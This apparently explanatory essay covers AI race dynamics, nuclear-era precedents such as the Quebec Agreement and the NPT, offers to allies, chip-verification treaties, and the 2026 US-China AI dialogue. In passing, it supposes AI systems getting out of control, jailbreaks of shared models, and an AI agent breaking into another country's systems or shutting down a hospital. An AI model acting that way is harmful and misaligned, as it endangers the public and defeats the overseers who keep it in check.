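Inspections could in principle show a rival whether a project complies with an agreement without revealing anything else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that an AI system could examine the project's code and report a single bit, yes or no. One bit a day for ten years adds up to about 456 bytes, far too little for the model's weights or a detailed description of a training method. But nobody has yet built an inspecting system that two hostile states would accept. Both governments would have to trust it, and the inspected one could show it the wrong code.

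### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner has the same fears but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a close race is the most dangerous situation, because neither side can stop to fix a misbehaving model without falling behind. A project with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety work and still be a year and a half ahead, while one with a three-month lead would lose it. He also thinks a clear lead would make an agreement possible. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States could offer it a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for supporting nonproliferation.

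Barnett and Scher expect a state-led AI project to end badly. Their ratings of four possible courses help show what they think it would gain.

| Course | Misuse | War | Loss of control | Harmful lasting political order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation, as today | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| US national project | Low | High | High | High |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
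| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Two people who favour the last row made these ratings. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project, under mutual threats of sabotage and under a halt, so keeping AI from terrorists is not in itself a reason to prefer a national project. The table would be less decisive for a reader who thinks an international halt is impossible, because the halt's good ratings depend on governments achieving it.

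Aschenbrenner's case depends on China letting the American lead grow. He wants the United States to make its offer when its victory is nearly certain, but that is when China would have the strongest reason to attack and the least time left to do so. A smaller lead would alarm China less but give the project less time for safety work. His argument would be stronger if the project made a credible offer early, before China had to choose between losing and fighting. But the United States would then be promising to share something it did not yet have, and China would have to believe that a later president would keep the promise.

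### How the United States cut off Britain

Allies have reason to doubt such promises too. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to combine their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it without each other's consent. A further note in September 1944 said that full collaboration should continue after the war. But the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of that collaboration by restricting the sharing of nuclear information with other countries, including Britain. Aschenbrenner cites the Quebec Agreement as a model for a project with close allies, but gives too little weight to this outcome.

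Congress ended the collaboration with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which made it a crime to pass nuclear secrets to any foreign country. Most members did not know about the wartime agreements, which Roosevelt had kept secret, but they knew about the arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, for spying for the Soviet Union. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, told Churchill years later that Congress would not have passed it if he had known about the Quebec Agreement.

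The American act was one reason Britain built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. British leaders had wanted a bomb since the war and did not want to depend on another country for their defence. But the act removed the main alternative and strengthened ministers who argued that Britain would count for little in Washington without a bomb of its own.

The United States still needed British help with uranium. The two countries shared the ore from the Belgian Congo, the best source at the time, and the growing American programme was running short. In January 1948 Britain gave up most of its share for two years, along with its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, and received some technical information in return. After Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, Congress changed the law to allow exchanges with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own weapons,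 and full cooperation resumed in 1958. The policy had kept nuclear weapons from Britain for less than seven years, and Britain regained American cooperation by building them.

Cutting off allies might fail sooner in AI, because a group of them with a tenth of the project's compute might match its first model in about a year. They also control more of the supply than Britain did. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. If the United States excluded these countries, it would be asking them to restrict their own exports for a project they could not use.

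### What a project could offer its allies

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave most countries a reason to accept a similar inequality. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

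In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up secret weapons programmes. Sharing civilian nuclear technology also helped India, which never joined the treaty, to develop a nuclear explosive. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

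A state-led AI project could offer allies use of its models, part ownership, or a share of what the models produce.

| Offer | What the ally gains | Why it might not be enough | What the project risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the models | Help with research, defence and public services | The United States can withdraw it in a day | Distillation and jailbreaks |
| Joint ownership | A vote on training and release, and its own staff inside | The partner that holds the data centres can act alone | More people who know the secrets |
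| Shared benefits | Medicines, software repairs or money | The ally learns little and cannot choose what the models work on | Very little |

Access to the project's models is the closest equivalent to civilian nuclear technology, but it is easier to withdraw. If relations break down, a country keeps a reactor it has bought, whereas a country that has been using a model hosted abroad keeps only the answers it has already received. Access is therefore safer for the project to offer but worth less to the ally. The June 2026 order that cut off foreigners' use of Anthropic's models made no exception for allies. An allied government would be unwise to give up its own AI development for a service that could be cut off the same way.

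Joint ownership would give allies a more durable stake. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led public-private partnership that would carry out the largest training runs for all its members. The members would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it worked, bring in the remaining developers and then seek agreements with adversaries. He expects such a project to be more legitimate and less threatening than one run by a single state or by large companies. The members could stop the host from acting alone by placing the data centres in several countries or by requiring keys from more than one government to run a model. They would also have to vet each other's staff, since the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British team.

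Shared benefits, such as new medicines, are the easiest thing for the project to offer, and it could extend them to countries it does not trust with the models. A vaccine for a designed pathogen protects the United States better if other countries have it too. But a country that could train a good model itself is unlikely to accept a promise of future medicines in return for restricting exports or closing a laboratory.

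The disarmament promise is the hardest part of the nuclear bargain to copy. Many non-nuclear states complain that the nuclear powers have not kept it. The equivalent for AI would be a promise that the project will eventually give up exclusive control, for example by releasing each model to members once open models had caught up with it. A project that planned to keep its lead permanently would have nothing comparable to offer.

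So far the United States has concentrated on protecting the supply of technology. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The signers agreed to protect sensitive technologies from "hostile actors" and to help enforce each other's rules. Proposed working groups would cover areas including AI security, supply chains and the use of AI in important industries. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign, although chip controls depend heavily on both.

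### What agreements would have to verify

An agreement with a rival needs a way to detect cheating. A ban on publishing dangerous models would be among the easiest promises to check, because anyone can see and test a published model, and inspectors would not have to enter a data centre. They might miss a model that someone secretly gave to a terrorist group, but a government has little reason to do that.

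Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which he compares to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. He points out that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide. The parties would first register each chip under an identity number, then record each change of owner and audit a random sample. Later they could add checks to the chips themselves.

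Random audits would find a large diversion quickly but could easily miss a small one. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and inspectors check 300 of them. If the owner has secretly sold 100, the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The chance is less than 40 per cent if the owner has sold 16, which is enough H100s to run a very large model. The agreement would therefore be better at stopping a country from collecting enough chips for training than at keeping a small cluster from a criminal group. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more compute. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better methods or training across scattered sites changed that.

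*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would require far more checking. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using purchase records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and inspectors would at first have constant physical access to monitored chips.

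The limit of 16 chips fits the limits on training quite well. At 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so their owner could break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but reaching 10^24 would take five years. Training methods that need less compute would weaken this protection. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, then after three years the same chips could match a present-day run of 10^24 FLOP in about 68 days. The treaty therefore also restricts research on algorithms, though compliance with that restriction is much harder to verify than the location of chips.

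| Agreement | What the parties must verify | How a party could cheat | Could a state-led project continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing dangerous models | What developers publish | Secret transfers | Yes |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Where chips are, and whether each importer applies the rules | Smuggling, false records | Yes |
| Belfield's allied project | How each partner uses the shared models | Private use by the host | Yes, under joint control |
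| The institute's treaty | Where nearly all chips are, what they compute, and what researchers work on | Hidden clusters, secret research | No |

The treaty would end a state-led project, because it caps compute at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in earlier American rules. It would also do little about stolen copies of existing models, since anyone could legally own enough chips to run one. The proposal acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist. It argues that the United States would gain little by stopping alone, because the nearest Chinese company would probably catch up in about six months.

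### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are discussing something much less ambitious. After the September 2026 summit, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in their names for the technology. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". Arab48 noted that the White House text did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents they would have to report.

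Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in the United States in September, and the governments set the second for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". That would help reduce the danger of mistaken attacks, but neither government can see the other's progress through a channel for discussing incidents.

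Specialists who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's systems or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to tell each other. The United States had no such general federal requirement in early December, so if a company didn't report an incident, Washington might have nothing to pass on. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thought the September summit might already have achieved close to the most that relations would allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead.

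A foreign ministry spokesman said China is willing to continue the talks but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position suits China because American chip rules exclude it, and most United Nations members are also excluded from frontier development. When the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings", according to Tseng. The Commerce Department released its rule against Chinese use of rented American chips on the day of the signing, three days before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Trump expected to meet Xi and advance the dialogue.
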